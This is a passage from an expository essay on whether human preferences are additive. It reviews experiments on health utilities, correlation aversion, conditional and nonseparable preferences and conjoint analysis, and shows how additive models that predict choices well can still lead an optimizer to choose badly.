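Individual students did much worse than the group. Even when Filko allowed a difference of 13 percentage points between the two answers, only 12 of the 57 passed all three tests of additivity, and 11 failed all three. Overall, the students failed 51% of the additivity tests and 32% of the utility independence tests.

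The average can pass because individual differences in opposite directions cancel out. If one student's answer rises from 50% to 70% and another's falls from 70% to 50%, the average is 60% both times, although both students have violated additivity. A group test detects only a shift that most people share.

Some of the individual failures must be noise. The procedure located each switching point only to within about five percentage points, and when students answered two of the questions a second time, the median changes were six and four points. But rounding alone would almost never produce a difference of eight points. The correlation between a student's two answers was also lower in the additivity tests (0.27, 0.30 and 0.52) than when students answered an identical question twice (0.63). So changing the second period did affect answers, though the effect may not reflect stable values. Students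 may instead have approached similar questions in different ways, since a change of more than 13 points would require a much stronger interaction than the one in the example above.

Some students may have passed the tests of utility independence only by ignoring what the options had in common. The researchers tried to discourage this by never asking the two halves of a test back to back. Filko's thesis also offers a method that avoids the problem, in which an analyst measures one attribute in steps of equal worth, then checks whether the steps remain equal when another attribute changes. With Bleichrodt, Doctor and Peter Wakker, Filko proved that the steps remaining equal is equivalent to utility independence.

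Whether the average is good enough depends on whether the optimizer decides for a whole group or for each person. Suppose half of a population values two periods of health at v₁ + v₂ + 0.2v₁v₂ and the other half at v₁ + v₂ − 0.2v₁v₂. If a health service chooses one programme for everybody and gives each person's utility the same weight, the interactions cancel and a plain sum ranks the programmes correctly. If it chooses a treatment for each patient separately, the same sum is wrong for every patient. Filko therefore supports QALYs for economic evaluation but recommends further tests of a patient's own preferences before doctors use them in individual decisions.

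The students were healthy, and Bleichrodt and Filko left out severe health states because people may want to live in them only for a limited time. They caution that their conclusions may not extend to such states. Their design also does not rule out distortions from loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than gains of the same size.

### A multiplicative index of health

The Health Utilities Index instead uses the multiplicative form, so that the effect of one health problem can depend on the others. Its third version describes health by eight attributes: vision, hearing, speech, walking, use of the hands, emotion, thinking and memory, and pain. Each has five or six levels, which gives 972,000 possible states.

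*Development of a multiplicative, multi-attribute utility function and eight single-attribute utility functions* (Noto, Shiroiwa and colleagues, 2020) estimated the formula for the Japanese version from interviews with 774 people. On a scale where the worst possible state is a loss of 1, the worst level of each attribute alone is a loss of between 0.46 and 0.63. These eight losses add up to 4.50, but in an additive formula they would add up to 1.

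In this formula, blindness reduces utility from 1 to about 0.42, deafness reduces it to about 0.54, and having both reduces it to about 0.22. Deafness therefore lowers utility by 0.46 for a sighted person and by 0.19 for a blind person. If the two losses were added, being both blind and deaf would rate as slightly worse than being dead.

To check the formula, Noto and colleagues asked another 263 people to value 53 health states directly. The agreement between the formula and the average stated values was 0.742 (95% confidence interval 0.592 to 0.843), on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. This is reasonably good for states whose values the formula largely had to predict, but it only measures agreement with averages. They did not test whether individuals satisfied utility independence, or compare the formula with one that allowed different interactions for different pairs of attributes.

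Somebody should also test directly whether people would rather risk being both blind and deaf than be certain of having one of these disabilities, as the formula implies. It gives an even chance of full health or both disabilities an expected utility of about 0.61, compared with about 0.48 for an even chance of losing only sight or only hearing. This is the opposite of the preference for balance in von Winterfeldt's experiment, and because the formula has a single interaction number, the same implication holds for every pair of attributes.

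### Does correlation aversion hold up?

Recent experiments on money support von Winterfeldt's finding, at least on average. Rohde and Yu studied payments at two dates, where each payment was, for example, equally likely to be €10 or €5. The payments could be positively correlated (both high or both low), negatively correlated (exactly one high), or independent. They asked subjects what immediate, certain payment would be as good as each arrangement. On average, subjects valued negative correlation most and positive correlation least.

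Two earlier studies found a similar preference by having people choose directly between positive and negative correlation. Such a choice draws attention to the difference and might exaggerate its importance. Rohde and Yu's subjects valued each arrangement separately, so this exaggeration is less likely to explain their results. Changing the framing of the questions affected the amounts people stated, mainly through their aversion to risk, but not the measured degree of correlation aversion.

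Subjects again varied a lot around the average. Depending on the measure, 21% to 31% preferred more correlation and 29% to 46% were indifferent to it. Adding up the separate payments loses nothing for an indifferent person in these gambles.

The three arrangements also provide a test of expected utility. Independent payments give each of the four possible combinations a probability of one quarter, which is the same as an even chance of the positively or the negatively correlated arrangement. Under expected utility, the independent arrangement's utility must therefore be halfway between those of the other two, even if the value of the payments together is not the sum of their separate values. Anyone who prefers negative correlation to independence must also prefer independence to positive correlation. Most subjects' preferences in these two comparisons did not match in this way, so Rohde and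 Yu conclude that expected utility fails for them, and a richer utility function would not be enough to describe their choices.

In studies that involve health, whether people prefer positive or negative correlation between attributes depends on the attributes. Attema, Frasch and L'Haridon (2022), in *Multivariate risk preferences in the quality-adjusted life year model*, found that people prefer quality and length of life to be positively correlated, as the QALY model predicts when health is constant. An even chance of 20 years in full health or 10 years at a quality of 0.5 has an expected value of 12.5 QALYs, while an even chance of 10 years in full health or 20 years at 0.5 has an expected value of 10. Extra years are worth more in good health, so quality and length of life are complements. Attema and colleagues found no definitive departure from the QALY model, though it fit people's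 choices better when they expected to live longer.

Von Winterfeldt had anticipated such cases with the example of shoes. People would presumably rather have an even chance of winning a pair or nothing than be certain of winning one shoe without knowing whether it will be the left or the right.

Attema, L'Haridon and van de Kuilen (2019), in *Measuring multivariate risk preferences in the health domain*, found correlation aversion between length of life and wealth for gains, but correlation seeking for losses. If the reversal depends on whether people see a given outcome as a gain or a loss, no utility function defined on outcomes alone can reproduce it. Maltepe (2020), in *Multivariate risk attitudes for quality of life and money*, a master's thesis based on an online questionnaire, found correlation aversion between quality of life and money.

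| Attributes | Usual preference | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Gasoline and beef | Balance | von Winterfeldt |
| Payments at two dates | Balance, with many people indifferent | Rohde and Yu |
| Length of life and wealth, gains | Balance | Attema and colleagues, 2019 |
| Length of life and wealth, losses | Good with good, bad with bad | Attema and colleagues, 2019 |
| Quality of life and money | Balance | Maltepe |
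| Quality and length of life | Good with good, bad with bad | Attema and colleagues, 2022 |

Evidence from other kinds of questions sometimes conflicts with these results. Attema, Krol and colleagues (2017), in *New findings from the time trade-off for income approach to elicit willingness*, cite evidence that extra wealth is worth more to people who are healthier or live longer. That would make health and wealth complements, whereas a preference for balance makes them substitutes. They also asked 550 Dutch adults how many years of life they would give up for a higher income. They point out that loss aversion can distort the answers, because people especially reluctant to lose years will appear to care less about income than they do.

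If someone sees quality and length of life as complements but length of life and wealth as substitutes, an optimizer that handles all three can't represent those preferences correctly with either a sum or the multiplicative form. The generalized additive form can represent both interactions, with one term for quality and length and another for length and wealth, but the analyst has to measure each interaction separately.

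## How often does what people want on one matter depend on another?

Someone who drinks red wine with meat and white wine with fish has a conditional preference that is easy to observe. Researchers can study such preferences by asking about guaranteed outcomes, so that the answers don't depend on how people treat probabilities. Their studies of menus, cars and politics give good reason to think conditional preferences are common. They provide much less evidence about the overall pattern of dependence, which determines whether an optimizer can find the best outcome.

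### Asking people to describe their preferences

*Beyond theory and data in preference modeling* (Allen, Chen and colleagues, 2015) argues that researchers should test models of preference, such as CP-nets, in controlled experiments with people. Records of past choices can mislead, for example because cleaning the data introduces bias or because people made the choices in a different setting. The paper describes the design of such an experiment and the obstacles to running it. *CP-nets: From Theory to Practice* (Allen, 2016) says that data from human subjects on combinations of attributes were still not readily available.

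Researchers therefore often test their methods on artificial preferences. In *Learning Tree-Structured CP-nets with Local Search*, Allen, Siler and Goldsmith (2017) generated random tree-shaped networks with 10 to 20 attributes, derived 100 comparisons from each and added errors. On average, the networks their program learned implied at least 75% as many of the comparisons as the original networks did. A program can therefore recover much of a tree from noisy comparisons, at least when those comparisons were generated from a tree.

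*A Psychological Study of Comparative Non-monotonic Preferences Semantics* (Da Silva Neves and Kaci, 2009) reports an early experiment with people. Thirty psychology students in Toulouse ranked eight menus and compared them in pairs. Each menu combined fish or meat, white or red wine, and ice cream or cake. From each student's answers, the researchers extracted three to seven general statements, such as "meat over fish" or "with white wine, fish over meat", and compared several ways of interpreting them. Under the "all else equal" interpretation, which CP-nets use, a student's statements contradicted one another in 36.6% of cases. The figure was 10% under a strong interpretation, in which "meat over fish" means that the student prefers every meat menu to every fish menu.

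These two figures are hard to reconcile. If someone prefers every meat menu to every fish menu, they also prefer meat when the wine and dessert are the same. Statements that are consistent under the strong interpretation must therefore be consistent under "all else equal" too, so the "all else equal" interpretation should not fail more often. Even a contradiction would not rule out a CP-net. The two statements in the example conflict only if the first applies to every menu, and a CP-net can avoid the conflict by making the preferred dish depend on the wine.

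*Representing Users' Real Preferences in Conditional Preference Networks* (Zitis, 2018), a master's thesis in Greek, comes closer to testing the networks themselves. Twelve people, nearly all aged 18 to 25, drew CP-nets of their taste in cars. The eight attributes each had two levels, such as supercar or affordable, classic or modern, and black or red. The participants then saw photographs of 20 cars and chose one car from each of the 190 possible pairs. They saw every pair twice, with the positions swapped, and reversed between 2.6% and 22.6% of their choices.

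This left 1,967 pairs on which a participant had chosen the same car both times. For 1,237 of them, a program using the participants' networks could not determine which car the participant preferred. In the other 730, the network's result matched the participant's choice 441 times (60%), compared with about half for guessing. One participant's network matched in 53 of 63 cases, and the other 11 networks matched in 58%.

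Careless answers cannot explain such a low figure. Participants reversed their choice on 14% of the pairs. If every answer had the same chance of being a slip, that chance would be about 7%, and a participant would rarely make the same slip twice. About 99% of the consistent choices would then reflect the participant's actual preference. The networks must have been wrong about many of those preferences, or the participants must have been responding to something the eight attributes left out. Zitis suspects that some cars looked good in their photographs, and that some participants may have misunderstood which way the arrows should point.

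The experiment therefore tests whether people can draw their own CP-nets, and most of these 12 did it badly. Their choices might still fit networks that they did not draw. In an earlier thesis that Zitis summarizes, Elena Papageorgiou used programs to learn networks from choices. The programs did considerably worse with people's choices than with artificial ones, and people who took part a second time chose differently.

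How unstable people appear also depends on the measure. Allen, Siler and Goldsmith cite a study in which people ranked ten kinds of sushi and rated them a few minutes later. In 68% of cases, the order implied by the ratings differed from the ranking. But ten items form 45 pairs, and a reversal in any pair counts as a difference. If pairs reversed independently, a one in 40 chance of reversal for each pair would produce the 68%.

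### Votes on linked issues

Political scientists call a preference nonseparable if what a person wants on one issue depends on the outcome of another. In *A Theory of Nonseparable Preferences in Survey Responses*, Lacy (2001) surveyed randomly selected residents of Franklin County, Ohio, by telephone and found that much of the public had such preferences on a wide range of issues. This is the most direct evidence here that nonseparable preferences are common outside the laboratory, although it comes from a single county.

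Nonseparable preferences can also make people look inconsistent when they are not. Suppose someone supports a tax cut only if public spending falls too. If an interviewer asks about the tax cut first, they may assume that spending will stay the same and say no. If the interviewer asks about spending cuts first, they may have those cuts in mind and say yes. Their answer can also change over the years as spending changes. In two survey experiments, *Nonseparable Preferences, Measurement Error, and Unstable Survey Responses* (2001) found that nonseparable preferences explained the effects of question order, while respondents' political knowledge, partisanship and ideology did not.

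An analyst who treats all such changes as random error will therefore discard some real information about how people's values are connected. An analyst could also make the opposite mistake, because a survey might create the connections it measures by making people think about several issues in a row. Lacy, in *Does Answering Survey Questions Create Nonseparable Preferences?*, designed a randomized experiment to check for this. Respondents listed the issues that came to mind when they thought about a topic, once at the beginning of the survey and once at the end.

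Voting on linked issues separately can produce a result that nobody wants. Suppose a town with three residents votes on a library, a swimming pool and a bus line. Each resident wants two of the projects and gets 4 points from each of those two, and nothing from the third. The town can afford any two projects, but building all three would require a tax that costs every resident 10 points. Each resident votes for their favourite combination:

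| Resident | Library | Pool | Bus line |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | For | For | Against |
| Second | For | Against | For |
| Third | Against | For | For |
| Result | Passes 2–1 | Passes 2–1 | Passes 2–1 |

The town builds everything, which gives each resident 4 + 4 − 10 = −2 points. This is the worst of the eight possible outcomes for all three residents, worse even than building nothing. An optimizer that asked people about each project separately and followed the majority would make the same mistake.

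The town could avoid this by voting on one project at a time and announcing each result before the next vote. If the residents voted for their favourite combinations until the last vote, the library and pool would pass. All three would then oppose the bus line, because it would bring the tax. This outcome would be worth 8 points to the first resident and 4 to each of the others. However, the order of the votes decides which project the town gives up. According to Lacy and Niou (2013), candidates can also gain an advantage by raising issues on which voters have nonseparable preferences.

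The residents' preferences would be easy to miss in a test of two projects at a time. With 1 for each project built and 0 otherwise, the first resident's utility is

u = 4l + 4p − 10lpb,

where l, p and b stand for the library, pool and bus line. As long as there is no bus line, the library and pool pass the coin-flip test, since both gambles average 4 points. With a bus line, an even chance of both or neither averages −1 point, while an even chance of one or the other still averages 4. A researcher who left the bus line out of the questions would conclude that the library and pool do not interact.

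Other surveys find too much dependence. An American voter may prefer a president from one party only if the other party controls Congress. *Measuring Preferences for Divided Government* (Lacy, Niou and colleagues, 2017) found that some Americans do want divided government and vote to bring it about. It also found that both the usual survey question and inferences from voters' ideological positions exaggerate how many do.

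Legislators can also have nonseparable preferences, including on matters that aren't yes/no choices. In many models of voting in legislatures, each politician has an ideal point, and a proposal is worse for them the further it is from that point. *Nonseparable Preferences in the Statistical Analysis of Roll Call Votes* (2023) explains that when preferences are nonseparable, the direction of the difference matters as well as the distance. For example, a legislator who dislikes deficits may accept spending £10 million above their ideal level if taxes are also £10 million above their ideal level, but not if taxes are £10 million below it, even though both budgets are equally far from the ideal point.

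### What averages hide in conjoint experiments

In a conjoint experiment, people choose between profiles, such as political candidates who differ in age, party and experience. Researchers set the attributes at random, so they can compare how often people choose profiles with and without a given attribute. The usual summary is the average marginal component effect, which is how much an attribute changes a profile's chance of being chosen, averaged over the other attributes.

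This average can completely hide a conditional preference. In the care plan, treatment adds 8 points with consent and subtracts 10 without it. If half the plans in an experiment include consent, treatment contributes −1 point on average and appears slightly harmful. If 60% include consent, it contributes 0.8 points on average and appears slightly beneficial. The patient's values are the same in both experiments, and the averages differ only because the mix of plans does. Neither average matches the effect of treatment in any actual plan.

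*Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis* (2022) proposes a method that can detect effects hidden in this way without assuming any formula for people's choices. The researchers first measure how strongly an attribute is related to people's choices, using a machine-learning model that can pick up complicated interactions. They then replace the attribute's values with random ones, drawn in the same way as the originals, and measure again. Repeating this many times shows how strong the relationship would look if the attribute made no difference. If the relationship is stronger in the real data than in nearly all the random versions, they conclude that the attribute affects at least some choices.

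Randomization makes this test valid even if the machine-learning model is poor. A poor model only makes the test more likely to miss an effect. The same approach can test whether one attribute's effect depends on the level of another, which is the more relevant question for an optimizer. A positive result shows that some dependence exists, but not what the utility function is.

Interactions are also harder to detect than average effects. With two yes/no attributes, researchers estimate an average effect by comparing two halves of the sample. To estimate an interaction, they compare two differences between quarters of the sample, which doubles the margin of error. Detecting an interaction as large as an average effect therefore takes four times as many answers, and detecting one half as large takes 16 times as many. An experiment large enough to measure every average effect can miss most of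 the interactions, so not finding them is weak evidence that what people want is a sum of separate preferences.

Searching for interactions everywhere also produces false alarms. Ten attributes form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three. Even if no attributes interacted, testing every pair and group of three at the usual 5% level would produce about eight false alarms. Stricter tests would reduce that number but would need even larger samples.

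### Do moral considerations add up?

An optimizer that gets a conditional preference about cars wrong does little harm, but a mistake about which patient should receive a kidney can be serious. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) is a qualitative study of such kidney decisions. A simple linear model would give each patient points for attributes such as having children, time spent waiting and the years of life they would gain, and recommend whoever has the most points.

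Researchers can test such a model without gambles by changing something that two patients have in common. Suppose one patient has a young child and the other has waited two years longer. If a transplant would give either of them 15 more years, someone might choose the parent, who could then raise the child. If it would give either of them only six months, the same person might choose the patient who has waited longer. In a linear model, the years gained add the same number of points to both patients' scores, so they can't affect the choice. The researchers would also have to repeat the original question, because people sometimes answer the same question differently.

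Philosophers have long questioned whether moral considerations can be added together. In 1903, G. E. Moore warned against assuming that the value of a whole equals the sum of the values of its parts, and called the exceptions organic unities. Familiar examples in *The Significance of Value Additivity* include a team of mediocre footballers who beat brilliant individualists by playing well together, and a knife and fork, which are much more useful as a pair than separately.

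These examples are easy to explain away because they concern usefulness. If the objective counts goals scored or meals eaten instead of players or cutlery, the interactions become part of the optimizer's model of the world, as in Keeney's example of air pollution. One of Moore's examples is harder to explain away. He thought that a person's wickedness and pain are both bad, but that wickedness with a fitting punishment can be better than wickedness alone. Anyone who agrees is making a claim about what is good in itself, so better forecasting cannot remove the interaction.

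In *The additive fallacy*, Kagan (1988) criticizes a common way of arguing about moral factors. To find out whether killing is worse than letting die, for example, a philosopher might compare two cases that differ only in that respect. In James Rachels's pair, one man drowns his young cousin in the bath to get an inheritance. Another intends to do the same, but finds his cousin already drowning and just watches. If both men seem equally bad, the philosopher concludes that killing is not in itself worse than letting die.

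The conclusion follows only if the difference has the same effect in every case, as it would in a sum, and a comparison made in one setting cannot show that it does. Someone could believe that killing is usually worse than letting die but that the difference disappears when both agents act from the same wicked motive, or in self-defence. In the care plan, comparing only patients who consent would wrongly suggest that treatment is always good.

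The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz replies that when values seem not to add up, we have usually misidentified what we ultimately value. Suppose someone thinks they want to be rich and famous, but would get 3 points from being just one, 2 from being both and 0 from being neither. Schwarz suggests that this person may also value not being both. If being rich and being famous are worth 3 points each and not being both is worth 4, the totals are 7 for just one, 6 for both and 4 for neither. Subtracting 4 from each gives the original numbers.

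Like merging attributes, this strategy always works if taken far enough, because value can be assigned only to complete outcomes. But an optimizer must then evaluate each outcome as a whole, so the sum doesn't simplify its task. Schwarz believes that most value systems can be broken down into smaller parts, which would help. How small those parts are is an empirical question that Schwarz's argument does not settle.

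Tucker defends another additive idea, the metaphor of weighing reasons on a scale, against Jonathan Dancy and other critics. The metaphor allows a consideration to have different weights in different situations. A doctor could put the benefits of treatment on the scale for patients who consent and leave them off for those who refuse. Weighing can therefore be the right way to make each decision, but an optimizer that has to handle every case would have to account for how the weights change.

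### The missing evidence on treewidth

None of these experiments measures the treewidth of anyone's preferences, which governs how hard it is to find the best outcome, and their designs would not allow it. With three attributes, as in the menus, the treewidth cannot exceed 2. With eight yes/no attributes, as in the study of cars, it cannot exceed 7, and a computer could check all 256 outcomes instantly anyway. Treewidth matters only when there are too many attributes for an experiment to cover every combination.

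The car networks do not provide much evidence about larger problems either. Participants drew between four and 11 arrows each, but the number of arrows is a poor guide to treewidth. If seven arrows linked the eight attributes in a chain, the corresponding utility function could have a treewidth of 1. If all seven pointed to the same attribute, its term would cover all eight attributes, and the treewidth would be 7. Most of the networks also predicted choices poorly, so the treewidth of a drawing might not match that of the person's preferences.

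Experiments that test a few attributes at a time can estimate how often interactions occur, but two people with the same number of interactions can have very different treewidths. In the 60 by 60 grid described earlier, 7,080 of the roughly 6.5 million pairs interact, and the treewidth is 60. If the same 3,600 attributes were in a line and each could interact only with the nearest two on either side, there could be up to 7,197 interactions. The line could therefore also have exactly 7,080, but its treewidth would be 2. A researcher who tested random pairs would find about one interaction in every 915 pairs in both arrangements, although only the line is easy to optimize.

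Testing every pair would not solve the problem unless the tests were very accurate. Suppose someone's values cover 100 attributes that do not interact, so the true treewidth is 0. A researcher who tested all 4,950 pairs at the 5% level would find about 248 false interactions, and each attribute would appear to interact with about five others. Random graphs with that many edges typically have a large treewidth, so the researcher would wrongly conclude that this person's values are hard to optimize. Pairwise tests can also miss real interactions. If the tests always left out the third project, they would not detect the residents' shared dislike of building all three.

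## Why can an additive model predict choices well and still choose badly?

A weighted sum usually predicts people's judgements well, although we would expect it to predict them poorly if what people want on one matter often depends on another. In studies from the early 1970s, researchers scored options with a weighted sum and compared the scores with people's overall ratings or rankings. According to von Winterfeldt, the correlations were usually above 0.8 and often above 0.9. A correlation of 1 means that the two sets of numbers rise together in a straight line, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship.

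These people's preferences may have been additive, but in 1974 the psychologists Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan argued that a sum can also closely approximate preferences that are not. If they were right, a sum can predict people's ratings even when those people fail the tests of independence, so a high correlation is weak evidence that the sum would choose well.

### Why sums fit so easily

Dawes and Corrigan argue that an additive model predicts choices well under two conditions. First, more of each attribute must be better whatever the levels of the others, though the analyst may rescore some attributes to make this true. Second, people's judgements must contain errors.

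*Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (Dawes, 1972) describes an experiment in which subjects estimated the worth of ellipses that differed in size, eccentricity and greyness. The experimenters had calculated the worth as ij + jk + ik, where i, j and k are the scores on the three dimensions. Every term is an interaction between two scores, so an ellipse that scores highly on one dimension and zero on the other two is worth nothing. Yet an equally weighted sum of the three scores correlated with worth at 0.97, because the sum and the worth are both high when all three scores are high and both low when all three are low.

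Measurement error is another reason weighted sums can predict well. Suppose a job requires both maths and writing, and brilliance at one can't make up for being unable to do the other. If the tests were perfect, the employer would require a pass in each. But when the tests are imperfect, an applicant who narrowly passes both may well lack one of the abilities. If the writing score is far above the pass mark, only the maths result is in doubt, so a high score on one test partly compensates for a narrow pass on the other. Dawes shows that as the error grows, the boundary of the best hiring rule approaches a straight line, like the boundary of a weighted sum. But the job still requires both abilities, so an optimizer that could set the abilities directly couldn't make up for the lack of one by raising the other.

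Dawes concludes that sums are very useful for prediction but "lousy models of human judgment", because data fit them too easily.

### How well simple sums predict

Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, compares human judges with several kinds of sum in five studies. The judges included clinical psychologists who tried to tell from a personality test whether patients would be diagnosed as neurotic or psychotic, and students who predicted other students' grades. The figures are correlations with the actual outcome:

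| Prediction | Judges | Sum imitating each judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
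| Worth of ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | Not given |

Dawes and Corrigan drew 10,000 sets of random weights per study, fixing only the direction of each attribute's effect. On average, the resulting sums did at least as well as the judges in every study. Equal weights did better still, and in three of the four available comparisons they beat weights fitted by regression, because the samples were too small to estimate weights reliably. Individually, only 5 of the 29 clinicians and none of the 80 Illinois students did better than the equally weighted sum.

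This is good evidence for Dawes's view that people are better at choosing which attributes to look at than at combining them. A sum ignores interactions, but that alone doesn't make an expert's overall impression better than the sum.

Critics objected that a correlation doesn't measure how serious particular mistakes are. Dawes replied that most social choices are comparative, such as admitting the best of those who apply, so a model should be judged by how well it ranks the options. This defence is fair when the options resemble the cases in the study. But a ranking that is good on average can still be wrong at the top or for a rare kind of case.

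### A sum that fits the care plan

Suppose an analyst fits a sum to a sample of care plans whose true worth is known. In the sample, 90% of patients consent, half are treated and half have a companion, all independently. The weights that minimize the average squared error give

−8.1 + 6.2t + 11c + 3p.

Treatment gets 6.2 points because it adds 8 for the 90% who consent and subtracts 10 for the 10% who don't. Consent gets 11, the average of the 20 points it adds with treatment and the 2 it adds without it.

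| Consent | Treatment | Companion | Share of sample | True worth | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 22.5% | 13 | 12.1 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 22.5% | 10 | 9.1 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 22.5% | 5 | 5.9 |
| Yes | No | No | 22.5% | 2 | 2.9 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 2.5% | −7 | 1.1 |
| No | Yes | No | 2.5% | −10 | −1.9 |
| No | No | Yes | 2.5% | 3 | −5.1 |
| No | No | No | 2.5% | 0 | −8.1 |

Across the sample, the sum has a variance of 22.75 and the true worth has a variance of 30.04, so their correlation is √(22.75/30.04), or about 0.87. For patients who consent, the sum is wrong by 0.9 points and ranks all four plans correctly. For patients who refuse, it is wrong by 8.1 points. If no companion is available, it rates treating a patient who refuses at −1.9 and leaving them alone at −8.1, but the true values are −10 and 0.

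The correlation would be even higher if refusals were rarer, because the sample would include fewer of the patients for whom the sum is wrong. With 99% consent, the correlation rises to 0.98, while the error for patients who refuse grows to 8.9 points.

The overall results of using the sum would also look good. If 10% of patients refuse and companions are always available, the optimizer's plans are worth 11 points on average, compared with 12 for the best possible plans. But the entire loss falls on the patients who refuse, at 10 points each.

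### When more is always better

Treatment harms some patients, so the care plan does not meet Dawes and Corrigan's first condition. Meeting it would not be enough to prevent bad choices. Suppose a clinic needs one nurse and one bed for each patient, so the number of patients it can treat is the smaller of x, its number of nurses, and y, its number of beds. Adding nurses or beds never reduces the number of patients treated, so the clinic meets the condition. If x and y vary independently and evenly from 0 to 10, fractions included, x + y has a correlation of 0.87 with the number of patients treated. The best straight-line prediction from x + y is typically off by about 1.2 patients.

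Now suppose the clinic can afford ten nurses and beds in total. Equal weights give every split of the budget the same score, so the sum provides no guidance. In practice, estimated weights are rarely exactly equal. With weights of 0.51 for nurses and 0.49 for beds, the correlation is still 0.87, and the score of a split is

0.51x + 0.49(10 − x) = 4.9 + 0.02x.

The optimizer therefore hires ten nurses and buys no beds, which leaves the clinic unable to treat anyone. With five nurses and five beds, it could have treated five patients.

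Along the budget line, the correlation between the score and the number of patients is zero. Searching harder makes the result worse, as we can see by letting the optimizer choose from a limited number of random splits:

| Splits considered | Average patients under the highest-scoring split | Average patients under the best split |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 2 | 2.50 | 3.33 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 4.55 |
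| 100 | 0.10 | 4.95 |

Without the budget, maximizing the same sum would give ten nurses and ten beds, which is the best possible outcome. The optimizer can choose badly when it has to give up some of one attribute to get more of another.

An additive model of Dawes's ellipses has the same weakness. If a designer had nine points to divide among the three dimensions, putting three on each would make an ellipse worth 27. A designer who maximized a sum with slightly unequal weights would put all nine on the dimension with the largest weight and make an ellipse worth nothing.

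### Average error and error at the maximum

If a model's error is at most ε for every feasible option, its choice can be at most 2ε worse than the best. In the worst case, the model overrates the option it chooses by ε and underrates the best one by ε. For patients who consent, the care-plan sum is never wrong by more than 0.9, so it can lose at most 1.8 points. Any two of their plans differ by at least 3 points, so it always chooses the best one.

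A small average error gives no such guarantee. If the root-mean-square error is s, the error on cases that make up a fraction p of the sample can be as large as s/√p. In the care plan, s is 2.7 and 10% of patients refuse, so the error for them could be as large as 8.5 points and is actually 8.1. For an outcome that makes up a millionth of the cases, the error could be 1,000 times s. With 30 yes/no attributes, most of the billion or so outcomes will not appear in any sample of realistic size, so the analyst can only assume that the formula holds for them. A sum that ranks a few ordinary plans correctly can therefore fail when an optimizer searches all billion outcomes.

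Using a more flexible model does not always solve this problem. *The Limitations of Optimization from Samples* (Balkanski, Rubinstein and Singer, 2015) shows this for coverage functions. Suppose a city can build a limited number of libraries, and the worth of a plan is the number of people with at least one library nearby. From a polynomial number of random examples, a program can learn to predict the worth of nearly all similar plans closely. If it could look up the true worth of any plan, it could also find a good one quickly. But with only the examples, no method can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best possible worth, even with unlimited computing time.

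In the proof, one group of sites is much better than the others when a plan uses many of its members. Small plans don't reveal which group it is, because good and bad sites contribute equally to them. Large plans don't either, because they include enough sites of another kind to serve everyone, whatever else the city builds. The examples are therefore the same whichever group is the good one.

Balkanski and colleagues also show that sums are an exception. When the true function is additive, each item contributes the same amount in every combination, so ordinary examples contain enough information to find a nearly optimal plan. An analyst who fits a sum to values that are not additive relies on the same reasoning, but it doesn't apply, because an item's contribution then depends on what it is combined with.

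*Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews similar impossibility results for other problems, including one for convex functions, which are bowl-shaped and normally easy to minimize. It then proves that for several standard search methods, it is enough for a model to be accurate at the points the method visits on its way to an answer. In the care plan, an analyst who checked the two options for a patient who refuses and has no companion would find the mistake immediately, while one who checked a thousand typical plans might conclude that the sum was good.

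### When the wrong weights do little harm

Dawes attributes the success of random weights to a "flat maximum", meaning that weights some distance from the best ones perform almost as well. *Costs and Payoffs in Perceptual Research* (von Winterfeldt and Edwards, 1973) shows how such flatness arises in psychology experiments. Suppose a subject earns one cent for correctly saying which of two objects is brighter, and nothing for a wrong answer. The best rule is to name the first object whenever the probability that it is brighter exceeds ½. If all probabilities are equally likely to come up, this rule earns 0.75 cents on average, and a cutoff of p instead of ½ earns (p − ½)² cents less. Any cutoff between ¼ and ¾ therefore earns at most about 8% less than the best rule. The loss is small because a wrong cutoff mostly changes the subject's answer when both answers are almost equally good.

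This argument works when a small error in the objective changes the choice only slightly. But in the clinic, changing the weight on nurses from 0.49 to 0.51 moves the whole budget from beds to nurses.

Dawes's version of the argument concerns predictions. If two attributes X and Y are uncorrelated and have the same variance, X + 2Y and 2X + Y correlate at 0.80. But if X and Y correlate at −0.9, the two sums correlate at −0.36, so they tend to rank options in opposite ways.

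McClelland (1978), in *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions*, argues that negative correlations between attributes are normal in decisions. Choosing between two applicants takes no formula when one has both better grades and better test scores. Discarding options that are worse in every respect leaves the Pareto frontier, the feasible options in which no attribute can be improved without worsening another. On the frontier, more of one attribute generally means less of another.

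Suppose the frontier is a quarter circle and the true weights are 0.75 and 0.25. Scores with equal weights account for only about 12% of the variation in worth along the frontier, but the option with the highest score still has 90% of the highest possible worth. Reversing the weights loses 40% of it. If the weights are in the right order, the losses are usually small, and McClelland suggests that ranking the attributes by importance may be accurate enough for most decisions. When the frontier is nearly straight, equal weights can lose as much as 47%.

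*Differential Weighting in Multi-Attribute Utility Measurement* (Newman, 1976) found that different weighting schemes led to different choices of the best car when applied to a motoring club's ratings of 24 cars on 11 attributes. McClelland calculates that the car chosen with equal weights scored 59 on the club's own scale, compared with 68 for the club's choice.

Dawes's main practical example, the choice of a bullet for the Denver police, is open to the same criticism. Policymakers could not agree how to weigh stopping an attacker against avoiding serious injury and protecting bystanders, so two researchers gave the three aims equal weight. They found a bullet that was better than the existing one on all three, which makes it an improvement whatever the weights. But it may not have been the best of the 80 available bullets. McClelland scores the bullets from 0 to 1 on stopping power and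 avoidance of injury alone, and finds that only three could be the best choice under some set of weights. Their scores, with stopping power first, are (0, 1), (0.28, 0.86) and (1, 0). Equal weights select the second. If the true weight on stopping power is 0.7, the second bullet scores 0.45 overall and the third scores 0.70, so using equal weights loses 35% of the best available score.

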